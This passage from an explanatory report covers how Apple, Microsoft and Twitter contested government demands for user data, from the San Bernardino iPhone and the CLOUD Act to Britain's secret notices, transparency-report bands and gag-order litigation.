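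The FBI later weakened its own case for a law. Its director, Christopher Wray, had said repeatedly that agents had failed to open nearly 7,800 devices in a single year. In May 2018 the bureau admitted it had miscounted, and *The Washington Post* reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Three Republican senators introduced a similar bill in 2020, and it failed too. Apple's refusal caused a lot of hostility in Washington but little backlash, if laws and lost contracts count for more than speeches.

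### Sales, shares and reputation

Apple's revenue for the quarter ending in late March 2016 was $50.6 billion, 13 percent less than a year before, and iPhone unit sales fell by 16 percent, the first such decline in the product's history. Weaker demand in China and a comparison with an exceptionally good year for the iPhone 6 are more likely causes than Trump's call for a boycott. Apple had already forecast revenue of $50 billion to $53 billion on January 26, three weeks before the court order. Revenue also fell much more in Greater China (26 percent) than in the Americas (10 percent), where an American boycott should have had the most effect.

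These figures rule out a large boycott but not a small one, because the forecast range spanned $3 billion, the dispute covered less than half of the quarter, and people replace their phones only every few years. The figures also can't show whether the refusal won Apple any customers.

Investors seemed unconcerned. Apple's shares rose about 9 percent between the day of the order and the day the FBI withdrew, while the S&P 500 rose about 7 percent. Many other things affect Apple's share price, so the small difference means little.

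There is even less evidence about the brand. A Morning Consult poll of 1,935 registered voters on February 24 and 25 found 51 percent in favor of unlocking the phone, according to Fox News' *Americans are siding with the FBI in iPhone battle with Apple* (2016). The poll also found that 38 percent viewed Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, favorably, the second-best rating among the technology executives included, according to a copy of The Verge's report. Without a rating from before the dispute, nobody can tell whether the dispute helped or hurt him. Apple's later behavior is perhaps more informative. By 2019 it was advertising privacy on billboards, so its managers evidently did not think the refusal had damaged the company.

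### Making the phone harder to open

The 2016 order would have worked because the protections on Farook's phone were in software that Apple could replace. Some of Apple's later changes shut out companies that sold unlocking tools to the police, and others removed Apple's own ability to do things that a court could order.

By early 2018, police forces could buy GrayKey, a small box costing $15,000 or more that plugged into an iPhone's data port and guessed the passcode. That July, Apple released an update that disabled data transfer through the port an hour after the phone was last unlocked. The phone would still charge, but a box plugged in after that could not communicate with it. Police often need more than an hour to get a seized phone to a laboratory, let alone to obtain a warrant. Apple said that it was defending customers against criminals and did not design its security to frustrate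 the police.

The port restriction did little to limit what the government could make Apple do, because Apple could still sign a version of its software without it. The restriction may even have helped the government in court, since prosecutors can argue more convincingly that they need Apple's help if Apple shuts out vendors like the one that ended the San Bernardino case.

Farook's iPhone 5c was one of the last models without a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that checks the passcode and enforces delays between guesses. On phones that have one, replacing the main operating system does not remove the delays. But the Secure Enclave also runs software signed by Apple, so a court could in principle order Apple to weaken that software instead.

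From late 2020, Apple's new phones included a further safeguard, which the company describes in its published security guide. A storage chip holds a secret value that the phone needs to decrypt the user's files, and the chip keeps its own count of guesses:

1. Someone enters a passcode, and the Secure Enclave combines it with the phone's unique secret number and sends the result to the chip.
2. The chip adds one to its count and checks the result.
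3. If the result is correct, the chip releases the secret value and resets the count to zero.
4. If the count passes a fixed maximum, the chip erases the secret value, and nobody can read the files again.

The chip's program is in read-only memory, so Apple cannot alter it after the phone leaves the factory. An order like the one in 2016 could still require Apple to remove the delays between passcode attempts, but Apple has no evident way to give the FBI unlimited guesses.

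Apple also cannot repair flaws in read-only code, so others may be able to open a phone that Apple cannot. In September 2019 a security researcher published a flaw in the permanent startup code of every iPhone from the 4s to the X, which Apple could fix only in new phones.

### The backups Apple could still read

While Apple was strengthening the iPhone's security, it kept the keys to most of the data customers stored in iCloud, including backups of their phones. With a warrant, investigators could often get messages and photos from a backup without unlocking the phone. They had done this with Farook's older backups.

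Apple had planned to close this route as well. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the company had told the FBI about two years earlier that it would offer end-to-end encrypted backups, which only the customer could decrypt. FBI officials objected because the change would take away their most effective way of getting evidence from iPhone users. By the following year Apple had dropped the plan. Reuters relied on six unnamed people from Apple and the FBI and could not establish exactly why. One former employee said Apple did not want to be attacked for protecting criminals, sued, or used as an excuse for new laws. Apple may also have worried that customers who forgot their passwords would lose their data.

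If the political explanation is right, this was the greatest harm from the 2016 dispute, though it doesn't appear in court records or sales figures. After winning the public fight over one phone, Apple privately kept a weakness that affected hundreds of millions of people. The access was valuable to investigators. Reuters reported that American authorities obtained backups or other iCloud content in 1,568 cases, covering about 6,000 accounts, in the first half of 2019.

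The report appeared during a second public dispute over a terrorist's phones. On December 6, 2019, a Saudi air force officer training at the naval air station in Pensacola, Florida, shot and killed three American sailors. He had two iPhones, a 5 and a 7 Plus, and had fired a bullet into one of them. FBI technicians got both working again but did not have the passcodes. On January 13, 2020, Attorney General William Barr said Apple had given no "substantive assistance". Apple replied that it had answered requests within hours and handed over gigabytes of data, including iCloud backups, but would not build a back door. Trump, now president, complained the next day that his administration helped Apple on trade while Apple refused to unlock criminals' phones.

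This time the government did not go to court. In May 2020 the FBI announced that it had opened the phones without Apple and had found contacts between the gunman and al-Qaeda. Barr and Wray criticized Apple for the four-month delay, and Wray said that the FBI's method would not work on many other phones. The episode did little to help the government's legal position because, as in 2016, the FBI had succeeded without the help from Apple that it had called essential.

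In December 2022, Apple finally offered encrypted backups, first to American customers, through a feature called Advanced Data Protection. When a customer turns it on, the keys for backups, photos, notes and most other iCloud data stay on the customer's devices, so Apple can give investigators with a warrant only encrypted files. The FBI said it was deeply concerned about the feature. Apple still holds the keys for iCloud mail, contacts and calendars, as *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains. It can also read the backups of everyone who leaves the feature off, which is the default.

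With Advanced Data Protection, Apple can therefore truthfully respond to a warrant for a protected backup by saying it does not have the key. But Apple still writes the software that creates and stores the keys, and it could write an update that sent copies to its own servers. The defense depends on whether a government may make a company change its design. This is unsettled in American law, because Burr and Feinstein's bill failed and the San Bernardino case ended without a ruling, but Britain has a statute on the subject.

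### Britain's secret notices

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice. The notice obliges the company to develop and maintain the ability to carry out warrants, which can include removing encryption the company has applied, but it does not itself authorize surveillance, as Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *How the Government Lost Control of Neither Confirm Nor Deny*. The company may not reveal the notice without permission. In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple such a notice covering the iCloud data of users worldwide, including data under Advanced Data Protection, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. After news of the notice leaked in February, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government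 served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judged that Apple had in effect complied by doing so. That seems right for new British users, whose backups Apple can read, but the withdrawal gave Britain no access to protected accounts elsewhere. It also did not remove the feature from existing British users. Apple has told them they will have to turn it off, but had set no deadline by November 2026.

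The US government sided with Apple against the British demand. Trump, who had once called for a boycott of Apple over encryption, compared the demand to something one hears about in China. In August 2025 his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The next month the Home Office issued a new order limited to British users, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new 'backdoor' order over Apple encryption*. The article questioned how Apple would distinguish British citizens in America from Americans in Britain. British officials told the *Financial Times* that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw the order. American pressure seems to have protected Americans' data but did not restore the feature in Britain. In October the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's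 first case because of a "change in circumstances".

Apple filed a second complaint in July 2026. The government had refused to say whether it had given Apple a notice, but on November 19 the tribunal confirmed that it had (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson 2026). The government had argued that confirmation would harm national security. The judges inferred that it had authorized the press briefings behind earlier reports, so adversaries would learn little from official confirmation. Keenan and Basri say that no court had previously confirmed such an order against the government's wishes. The contents of the notice remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, when Apple will argue that the act does not let ministers regulate what security a company offers its customers. If Apple loses, it will no longer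 be able to refuse demands in Britain by saying it lacks the technical means to comply, because the law will require it to keep those means. It could still withhold a feature there, as it has done since 2025, or leave the market.

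## Microsoft's emails in Ireland and the CLOUD Act

Apple never got a ruling on Farook's phone because the FBI found another way in. Microsoft won a ruling from a federal appeals court in its own dispute, but lost it less than two years later when Congress changed the law. The government had made the most ordinary kind of access demand, for copies of emails that Microsoft already held. Microsoft objected because it stored them in Ireland.

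### What Microsoft handed over

On December 4, 2013, Magistrate Judge James Francis in New York issued a warrant under the Stored Communications Act for an msn.com email account. He had found probable cause to believe that someone was using it for drug trafficking. The warrant covered every email in the account, along with address books, files and records identifying the user.

Microsoft's staff found that the emails were in a data center in Dublin. The company stored email near its users to make the service faster, and it judged their location by the country they selected when opening an account, which it did not verify. After moving an account to Dublin, Microsoft deleted the American copies except for some address-book entries and basic account data, according to sworn statements in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Joint Appendix* (2017). Microsoft gave prosecutors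 what it still had in the United States, including the customer's address book, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap (2018). It withheld the emails and asked Francis to quash that part of the warrant.

Microsoft's compliance team in California and Washington State could have retrieved the emails from Dublin using its own computers, without help from anyone in Ireland. But the company argued that American investigators should ask the Irish authorities for them under a mutual legal assistance treaty, an agreement by which countries collect evidence for each other. Irish police would then get an order from an Irish judge. Microsoft also told Irish police to use the treaty when they wanted emails stored in America.

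Michael McDowell, a former Irish attorney general whom Microsoft had hired as an expert, swore that Ireland rarely refused requests under the treaty and handled them efficiently. Francis called the process cumbersome and noted that the United States had no such treaty with some countries.

### Contempt without a fine

Francis ruled against Microsoft in April 2014, and Chief Judge Loretta Preska upheld his decision on July 31. Microsoft wanted to appeal, which generally requires a contempt finding first. It doubted that the rule applied to its case, but in September it agreed with prosecutors to ask Preska for a contempt finding so that nobody could later question the appeals court's jurisdiction.

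Preska held Microsoft in contempt on September 8 but imposed no fine. Under the agreement, prosecutors could seek penalties only if the criminal investigation changed materially, or if Microsoft lost its appeal and still refused to comply. The government never sought any. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Vacate the Judgment of the Court of Appeals* (2018) said the contempt finding "poses no real consequences".

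The government was probably gentler with Microsoft than it had been with Yahoo because both it and Microsoft wanted a higher court to settle the question, and because nothing suggested that the drug investigation was an emergency. Microsoft had also said only that it would hold out while it appealed. In court, the refusal cost Microsoft only its legal fees, and it kept the emails from prosecutors for more than four years.

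### Where the search would happen

The Stored Communications Act is older than the World Wide Web, and its text did not mention data stored abroad. American courts presume that such a statute applies only within the United States. The presumption is based on the idea that Congress usually legislates about domestic matters, and it reduces accidental conflicts with other countries' laws.

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test for applying the presumption:

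1. Does the statute clearly indicate that it applies abroad? If so, the presumption is overcome.
2. If not, what is the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the interest it protects? If the events that matter to that focus took place in the United States, the case is a domestic one and the statute applies, even if other events took place abroad.

The government conceded the first step, so the case depended on the second. If the statute's focus was disclosure, the relevant event would be Microsoft handing over the emails in America, but if its focus was privacy, the event was arguably the opening of a customer's mailbox in Dublin.

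Prosecutors compared the warrant to a subpoena, which requires its recipient to produce the records it controls, wherever they are stored. They relied on a 1983 decision that required a Swiss commodities trader, Marc Rich & Co., to produce business records it kept overseas. They also argued that no American agent would enter Ireland, since Microsoft's employees would retrieve the emails from the United States.

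On July 14, 2016, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, sided with Microsoft in *Microsoft v. United States*. Judge Susan Carney wrote for the court that Congress had chosen the word "warrant", which for centuries had meant permission to search a particular place, and that American warrants do not ordinarily reach foreign places. She distinguished the case of the Swiss trader, which had been made to produce its own records, because Microsoft was holding someone else's emails. She also found that the act focused on privacy, because it starts by forbidding disclosure and allows the government access only as an exception. The invasion of privacy would therefore occur in Dublin, where Microsoft would obtain the messages as the government's agent. The court quashed the warrant for the emails and cancelled the contempt finding.

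The ruling fits the word "warrant" well, but it fits less well with the concern for privacy. If the law protects the customer, the customer's nationality or home should presumably matter, but the court said that neither did. The record did not show who the customer was or where he or she lived. An American in New York could have put his mail beyond the reach of an American warrant by telling Microsoft that he was Irish, a problem that Francis had raised. Carney answered that practical difficulties could not override the text. Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result but was less sure that location should matter so much when emails are in the cloud. According to the Federalist Society's *Second Circuit Issues Landmark Decision Regarding Electronic Privacy*, he also wrote that it was up to Congress to modernize the act.

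### An even split

The government asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Three of the court's eleven active judges recused themselves, and the other eight split four to four. Rehearing required a majority, so the ruling stood. Two of the three judges who had decided the case could not vote, because Lynch had taken senior status and the other was a visiting district judge.

The four dissenters in the Second Circuit's *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017) thought that the act's focus was disclosure. Carney replied that American prosecutors nearly always receive evidence in America, so on the dissenters' view practically no demand would count as reaching abroad. She imagined a warrant served on the New York branch of an Irish email company for the messages of an Irish citizen who had opened the account in Ireland. Disclosure would break Irish law, and it would be strange to call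 the matter purely domestic. Her example shows that the place of disclosure can't be the only consideration, but it doesn't show that the place of storage should decide the question. She conceded that the act was outdated and that Congress was overdue to revise it.

Meanwhile, judges elsewhere were ordering Google to produce data it stored abroad, so a provider's duties depended on which court had issued the warrant. In October 2017, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the Microsoft case.

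The government again argued that the relevant act was disclosure in the United States, and that the appeals court should have looked for the focus of the section on warrants, not of the whole chapter. It said that a company that copies data already under its control is not seizing anything for the government, and that no precedent supported a special rule for caretakers. It told the justices that the 2016 ruling was a critical threat to public safety. At the hearing on February 27, 2018, the justices seemed divided, according to Shearman & Sterling (2018), and several asked why they shouldn't wait for Congress.

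### Congress answers the question

Twenty-four days after the hearing, on March 23, Congress passed and President Trump signed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, as part of a large spending bill. The act has three main parts.

The first settled Microsoft's case by requiring a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is in or outside the United States. This is the clear statement that the first step of the *Morrison* test requires, so courts no longer have to decide what the old act's focus was.

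The second part lets a provider ask a court to modify or cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor a resident of the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge then weighs the two countries' interests in what lawyers call a comity analysis. A government qualifies only if it has signed an agreement under the act. Ireland had no agreement in 2018, so this route would not have helped Microsoft in its dispute. The act also preserves any comity arguments that courts already accepted, but Microsoft had argued only that the earlier statute did not cover emails stored in Dublin.

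The third part authorizes those agreements. Before 2018 American law generally barred providers from giving the contents of emails to foreign police, who had to go through a treaty and an American judge. Under an executive agreement, a foreign government that the attorney general has certified can send its orders directly to American companies, and the United States gets similar access in return. Britain signed the first agreement in 2019 and Australia the second in 2021.

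Microsoft did not accept that the new law applied to a warrant from 2013. Prosecutors thought it did, but to avoid arguing about retroactivity, they applied for a new warrant on March 30 and got it the same day. On April 17, the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) noted that both sides agreed the new warrant had replaced the old one, and dismissed the case as moot. The justices also threw out the 2016 ruling and told the lower courts to cancel their decisions against Microsoft (Howe, 2018, *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot*).

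The contempt finding against Microsoft and the appeals court ruling in its favor were both vacated. The government had pressed for the ruling to be vacated even though the CLOUD Act already overrode its main holding. It worried that other providers would cite what Judge Carney had written about caretakers and about companies acting as the government's agents.

Microsoft's victory rested on the meaning of a statute, so Congress could undo it by changing the law. Carney had said that her court took no view on what Congress could require in future. A constitutional ruling would have been harder for Congress to undo, but Microsoft had little prospect of one because a neutral judge had already found probable cause. Apple's win in Brooklyn also rested on the meaning of a statute, but Congress never agreed on a law against Apple's position, whereas it passed one against Microsoft's with Microsoft's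 support.

### Why Microsoft supported the law

In February 2018, while its case was before the Supreme Court, Microsoft joined Apple, Facebook, Google and Yahoo's owner, Oath, in a letter endorsing the CLOUD Act. The companies called the bill a logical solution for cross-border access to data.

One motive was surely the risk of losing at the Supreme Court. A defeat would have imposed the same duty, while the bill at least offered a procedure for objecting and a way to resolve conflicts between countries' laws. Those conflicts had been a problem for American providers because a foreign court could order them to hand over emails that American law forbade them to release.

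Microsoft had also given a commercial reason years earlier. In a June 2014 declaration, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court appendix, Microsoft vice president Rajesh Jha swore that foreign customers objected above all to the American government acting alone, and that their concern was "greatly reduced" when it seemed to be cooperating with their own governments. If Jha was right, agreements between governments would reassure customers more than a court victory that applied in only a few states. But the CLOUD Act does not require such cooperation, so an American warrant can reach data in a country that has no agreement.

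Civil-liberties groups thought the companies had given up too much. Under the treaties, an American judge had to find probable cause before a provider released anyone's emails to foreign police. Under an executive agreement, no American judge reviews the individual order, and the foreign country's legal standards apply. Foreign police may not target Americans, but they can collect an American's messages to somebody they do target. Critics also disliked that Congress had put the measure into a spending bill, where it got little debate.

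Naureen Shah of Amnesty International objected that each approval lasts five years. She told Courthouse News that a government's human-rights record can collapse in that time. Turkey, she said, might have qualified in 2012 or 2013 but became the world's largest jailer of journalists after the attempted coup of 2016. Congress can vote to block an agreement before it takes effect, but it does not review the orders that follow. Shah's objection applies mainly to later agreements, since Britain and Australia, the first two partners, are not the governments she had in mind.

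How much Microsoft gave up depends on how likely it was to win. It had a favorable ruling from one appeals court, but half of that court's eligible judges thought the ruling was wrong, and the Supreme Court was divided. Trading that position for a new law was probably sensible for the company. Its foreign customers, who had no vote in Congress, gained less from the trade. American prosecutors could now obtain their emails more easily, and under the new procedure a provider could not invoke the laws of the countries where most of these customers lived.

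The CLOUD Act is also weak evidence of political backlash, because Congress seems to have been updating an outdated law rather than punishing Microsoft. Nobody organized a boycott of the company. Apple, Amazon, AT&T, Verizon, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Irish government were among those who filed briefs in its appeal, most of them on its side.

### The foreign customers who were supposed to leave

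Microsoft's case offers better evidence about customer trust than Apple's, because it concerned business and government customers who sign large contracts and can explain why they don't renew them. In 2014 Jha said under oath that some foreign customers had put off moving to the cloud since the Snowden disclosures, while others had rejected Microsoft's cloud services or bought from providers they thought were beyond American jurisdiction. Some customers cited Francis's ruling. Jha predicted that American companies would lose market share.

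He gave no figures, and he was testifying for a company that wanted a judge to take the harm seriously. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had estimated that American cloud providers would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. The lower figure was based on losing about a tenth of the foreign market to competitors, and the higher one on losing a fifth. An analyst at Forrester, a research firm, estimated that the loss could reach $180 billion by 2016.

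Forrester's estimate of a $180 billion loss was implausible for cloud services alone. Jha cited forecasts by another firm, IDC, that spending on public cloud services outside the United States would be about $60 billion in 2017, more than 55 percent of the world total. The whole world market would then be about $109 billion at most. Forrester reached its higher figure by including hosting and outsourcing.

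The losses are hard to find in Microsoft's later results. Its cloud sales to businesses were running at $4.4 billion a year in mid-2014 and reached about $23 billion in the year to June 2018. The whole market was expanding, so this growth could still hide lost customers. Market share is a better test, and in Europe it moved the opposite way from Jha's prediction. European providers' share of their own market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group. By May 2026 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 70 percent, the chairman of a French parliamentary inquiry said at a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026).

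Customers did not leave American firms in those years in the numbers feared, though the firms might have done better without Snowden's disclosures. Microsoft's refusal does not seem to explain why customers stayed, because Amazon also did well, and it had only supported Microsoft's case without being a party to it. Price, features and the difficulty of moving a large organization's data probably mattered more to most customers than the legal risk.

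### "Under oath"

The legal risk became prominent again after Trump returned to office in 2025. On June 10 of that year, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, about data that Microsoft held through UGAP, which buys for French schools, town halls and other public bodies. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass this data to the American government without the French authorities' consent.

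According to heise's *Not sovereign*, Carniaux said he could not guarantee this under oath, but added that it had never happened. Microsoft checked each request and could refuse one that was formally unfounded, but it had to comply with valid ones. It needed the American authorities' permission to tell the customer.

The answer accurately described the CLOUD Act, which was then seven years old. Microsoft had just finished a project to keep European customers' data within Europe, but under the act the location of data makes no difference if an American company controls it. Microsoft's 2014 argument that emails in Dublin were a matter for the Irish courts no longer had any legal basis.

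In May 2026 Corine de Bilbao, the head of Microsoft France, told the Assemblée nationale that customers had been asking about the CLOUD Act systematically in recent months. She said that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public body's data to a foreign government and that its contracts promised to challenge every demand in court. She added that a request for content requires a judge and probable cause of a serious crime. She was broadly right about the judge, but American law does not limit these warrants to serious crimes. The contractual promise is worth something, since Microsoft had fought for more than four years over a single account, but it is only a promise to litigate, and the CLOUD Act removed the argument on which Microsoft had won.

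### Moving to local providers

Some European customers have begun to leave. The clearest case is the Health Data Hub, a French state platform that supplies medical data for research. The government created it in 2019 and then put it on Microsoft's cloud, in an arrangement meant to last two years. Documents given to the Senate inquiry suggested that a French host met the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. The Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, published in July 2025, called the choice a clear error, if not a political failing, because American law could apply to the data. In 2026 the platform chose a French provider, Scaleway. The European Commission has turned to Scaleway and other European companies for its agencies' move, according to the record of an April hearing at the Assemblée nationale (2026).

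These are important customers but a small part of the market. French public bodies still spend about €1.5 billion a year on software from suppliers outside Europe, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, a summary of the Assembly inquiry's report. Fear of American warrants is only one reason for leaving. heise reported that Europeans also worried that Washington might cut off their cloud services entirely, which a promise to fight warrants would not prevent.

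American companies have responded by selling services over which they claim to have less power. Orange and Capgemini run a French cloud called Bleu on Microsoft's technology, but Microsoft neither owns nor operates any of it. Thales has a similar arrangement with Google. A company that does not have possession, custody or control of the data has nothing to produce, much as if it were technically unable to reach it. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud with European staff and no operational control from outside Europe. Amazon still owns it, so an American court could decide that the data remains within Amazon's control. As a further defense, Amazon's representative told the Assemblée nationale that a company can only hand over data it can access, and that some of Amazon's systems prevent its own staff from reading what customers store.

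## Transparency reports and warrant canaries

A gag order may keep customers from ever learning of a demand for their own data, so they have to judge a provider by what it publishes about demands in general. A transparency report is a periodic account of how many government demands a firm received and how it answered them. A warrant canary is a regular statement that a firm has received no secret demand. If the statement disappears, readers are supposed to conclude that the firm has received one.

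### What a report counts

In April 2010, Google published the first transparency report by a large internet company. It covered the second half of 2009 and gave the number of requests for user data from each country, including 3,663 from Brazil and 3,580 from the United States. For China, Google showed a question mark instead of the number of censorship demands, because Chinese officials treat such demands as state secrets.

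Later reports usually separate demands for content, such as messages, from demands for account records, such as names and billing details. They also give the number of accounts involved and how often the firm disclosed anything. These figures are easy to misread because one request can name a hundred accounts, and one person can own several. Handing over a single billing record counts as a disclosure, just as handing over a whole mailbox does. If the share of requests that produce data falls, the firm may have become stricter, or the police may have sent more faulty requests.

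The reports leave out anything an agency obtains without asking the firm, such as by hacking or tapping a cable. Google's early reports also left out foreign-intelligence orders, so its users learned about PRISM from Snowden's documents. The totals also exclude what firms send to the authorities without a demand. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026. It separately lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. American law requires providers to report such material when they find it.

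In ordinary criminal cases, a gag order usually prevents a firm from telling the customer about a demand but not from counting it in the totals it publishes. The rules are much stricter for national security demands.

### Reporting in bands

Before 2014, the US government classified the number of national security demands that any company received. Google and Microsoft each sued in June 2013 for the right to publish more about their foreign-intelligence orders, as Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, wrote in *Standing Together for Greater Transparency*. In January 2014, the government settled with both companies and with Facebook, LinkedIn and Yahoo. It let companies report national security letters and FISA orders separately in bands of 1,000, or combined in bands of 250.

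Congress put these options into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 and added two more. The statute, reproduced by FindLaw, now offers four:

| Band width | What the firm reports | How often | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Letters, content orders and other orders separately, with some detail by legal authority | Twice a year | Letters: previous 180 days. Orders: 180 days ending at least 180 days before publication |
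| 500 | Letters, content orders and other orders separately | Twice a year | Same as above |
| 250 | One combined total | Twice a year | Previous 180 days |
| 100 | One combined total | Once a year | One year ending at least a year before publication |

A firm can also report the number of "customer selectors" targeted (identifiers such as email addresses) in bands of the same width, each starting at zero.

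Reporting national security letters in bands of 500 hides large differences between firms. A firm that received no letters would publish "0–499" for both letters and accounts. So would a firm that received one letter about one account, one that received a single letter listing 450 accounts, and one that received 498 letters about one account each. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can’t Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) made the same complaint about firms with 20 letters, 498 letters or none. An increase from 5 letters to 490 would not change the published band, but an increase from 499 to 500 would.

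The bands reveal more about firms that receive many demands. If a firm reports 0–499 orders but 12,000–12,499 affected accounts, it must have received at least one order. The bands conceal the most about small and new firms, whose customers might most want to know whether the firm has received its first demand.

The statute permits firms that are already under a gag to report in bands. On that wording, a firm that has never received a secret demand needs no permission to say so. A report of "0–99" is therefore evidence that a firm has received at least one demand, but weak evidence, because a firm can use bands from the start so that its first demand doesn't change the published figure.

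Under the two most detailed reporting options, a firm that receives its first FISA order for a new kind of product must also leave that order out of its transparency reports for 540 days, about a year and a half. The delay does not apply to a new version of an existing product.

The government must report its own totals more exactly. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the director of national intelligence to publish the total number of national security letters every year, along with the number of FISA orders and the estimated number of their targets. The public can therefore see roughly how much surveillance takes place nationwide, but not which companies receive the demands.

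### Twitter's ten-year request

Twitter was not part of the 2014 settlement and wanted to publish more than the settlement allowed. On April 1, 2014, it sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to give exact numbers, including zero where that was true. It also proposed narrower ranges starting at one, with 1–99 for letters and orders separately and 1–24 for both together.

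After five months, the FBI replied that these details were classified. It suggested that Twitter could instead tell users that surveillance affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of them. Users could not check that claim without the number Twitter was barred from publishing. Twitter sued in October 2014.

The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, at first found the FBI's explanations too general. She told the government to go ahead with security clearances for two of Twitter's lawyers. One of them, Lee Rubin, passed his background check, but the government refused to show him the evidence, saying he had no "need to know." Attorney General William Barr then invoked the state secrets privilege. The judge changed her mind after reading a more detailed classified statement in 2019, and she later ruled for the government.

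In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (March 2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision. Judge Daniel Bress applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, because the government was restricting speech based on its content. The restriction had to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Nobody disputed that national security was compelling, so the case depended on whether the government was hiding more than it needed to.

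Jay Tabb, a senior FBI official, had argued that exact figures would show whether surveillance of Twitter was growing or shrinking, whether the government was collecting messages or only records, and whether it had used a particular type of order at all. Terrorists and foreign spies could then switch to platforms that the government wasn't watching. He also argued that if Twitter won, other companies would publish the same details, and together these would form a map of American surveillance.

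The argument is plausible for current figures, and it explains why the government can publish a national total and still hide each company's share. It is harder to accept for numbers that were almost ten years old by the time of the appeal. Gonzalez Rogers had found that disclosure could still do grave harm years later, but outsiders cannot test her reasons. Bress wrote that his analysis depended "principally" on classified material, so Twitter, like Yahoo in 2008, lost largely because of evidence its lawyers could not read. Judge Lawrence VanDyke agreed with the result but thought the unclassified evidence was enough.

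Twitter also invoked *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 decision about film censorship. Under *Freedman*, a censor may block speech only briefly before a court reviews the matter, the review must be quick, and the censor must bring the case and prove it. The Ninth Circuit held that these rules did not apply because Twitter had learned the information from the government in confidence. EFF called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference" to claims of national security.

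The Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Twitter, by then renamed X Corp., on January 8, 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*. The company had spent almost ten years trying to publish figures covering a six-month period. It faced no penalty because it had asked permission before publishing, but it won no right to publish more than the statute already allowed.

### Microsoft's suit over gag orders

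Microsoft separately challenged gag orders in ordinary criminal investigations. Under the Stored Communications Act, a judge can forbid a provider from telling anyone about a demand, and the act sets no maximum length for the order.

In a lawsuit filed on April 14, 2016, Microsoft said it had received 5,624 federal demands for customer data in the previous 18 months, according to The Intercept's *Microsoft Says U.S. Is Abusing Secret Warrants* (2016). Of these, 2,576 (46 percent) came with gag orders. Microsoft's *Keeping secrecy the exception, not the rule* (2016) added that 1,752 of those orders (68 percent) had no end date. Microsoft might therefore never be able to notify the customers affected by nearly a third of the demands.

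Microsoft argued that the Fourth Amendment gives people a right to know when the government searches their property, and that the First Amendment gives the company a right to tell them. It said that police who wanted documents from a company's filing cabinets normally had to give notice, but once the company moved those documents to the cloud, police could get them from the provider and keep the customer from finding out. Microsoft accepted that secrecy was sometimes necessary, for instance when a suspect might destroy evidence, but objected that prosecutors were routinely getting gag orders without specific facts to support them.

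Microsoft also described an earlier dispute in which it refused to hand over emails until a court ruled on the secrecy order. The government wanted the company held in contempt, but Microsoft won on that point.

In February 2017, Judge James Robart let the First Amendment claim proceed but dismissed the Fourth Amendment claim, holding that Microsoft could not assert its customers' rights. Yahoo had won on that point in its secret case nine years earlier. The remaining claim never reached a judgment because the Justice Department changed its policy that October.

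Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein set out the new policy in a memorandum, *Policy Regarding Applications for Protective Orders Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2705(b)* (2017). Prosecutors had to assess the need for secrecy in each case, explain it with the available facts, and ask for no more than a year of secrecy "barring exceptional circumstances". They could seek extensions if the reasons persisted. Microsoft called the change "an unequivocal win for our customers" in *DOJ acts to curb the overuse of secrecy orders* and moved to dismiss its suit.

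The policy was not a secure win, because a footnote in the memorandum said that it created no rights anyone could enforce in court. It also did not apply to existing orders or national security letters. In June 2021, the Microsoft executive Tom Burt testified to the House Judiciary Committee, in *The need for legislative reform on secrecy orders*, that prosecutors were still overusing secrecy. Microsoft was then receiving 2,400 to 3,500 secrecy orders a year, up from about 1,700 a year in the period covered by its lawsuit. The policy may have shortened the orders, but they evidently remained common.

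The department has since relaxed the time limit. Microsoft had given up a constitutional claim that survived its first test in exchange for a policy that the government could loosen on its own. In the Congressional Record (2026) for August 31, a supporter of reform told the House that the policy now allowed gag orders of up to three years and that the department could ignore it "at will". The House passed the NDO Fairness Act that day, for the third time according to *RGS Applauds Third Passage of the NDO Fairness Act* (2026), a statement by the technology industry coalition Reform Government Surveillance. The bill would limit gag orders to 90 days, with renewals, and require judges to apply strict scrutiny. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 14, according to FastDemocracy's *NDO Fairness Act of 2025* (2025), and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless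 the Senate acts.

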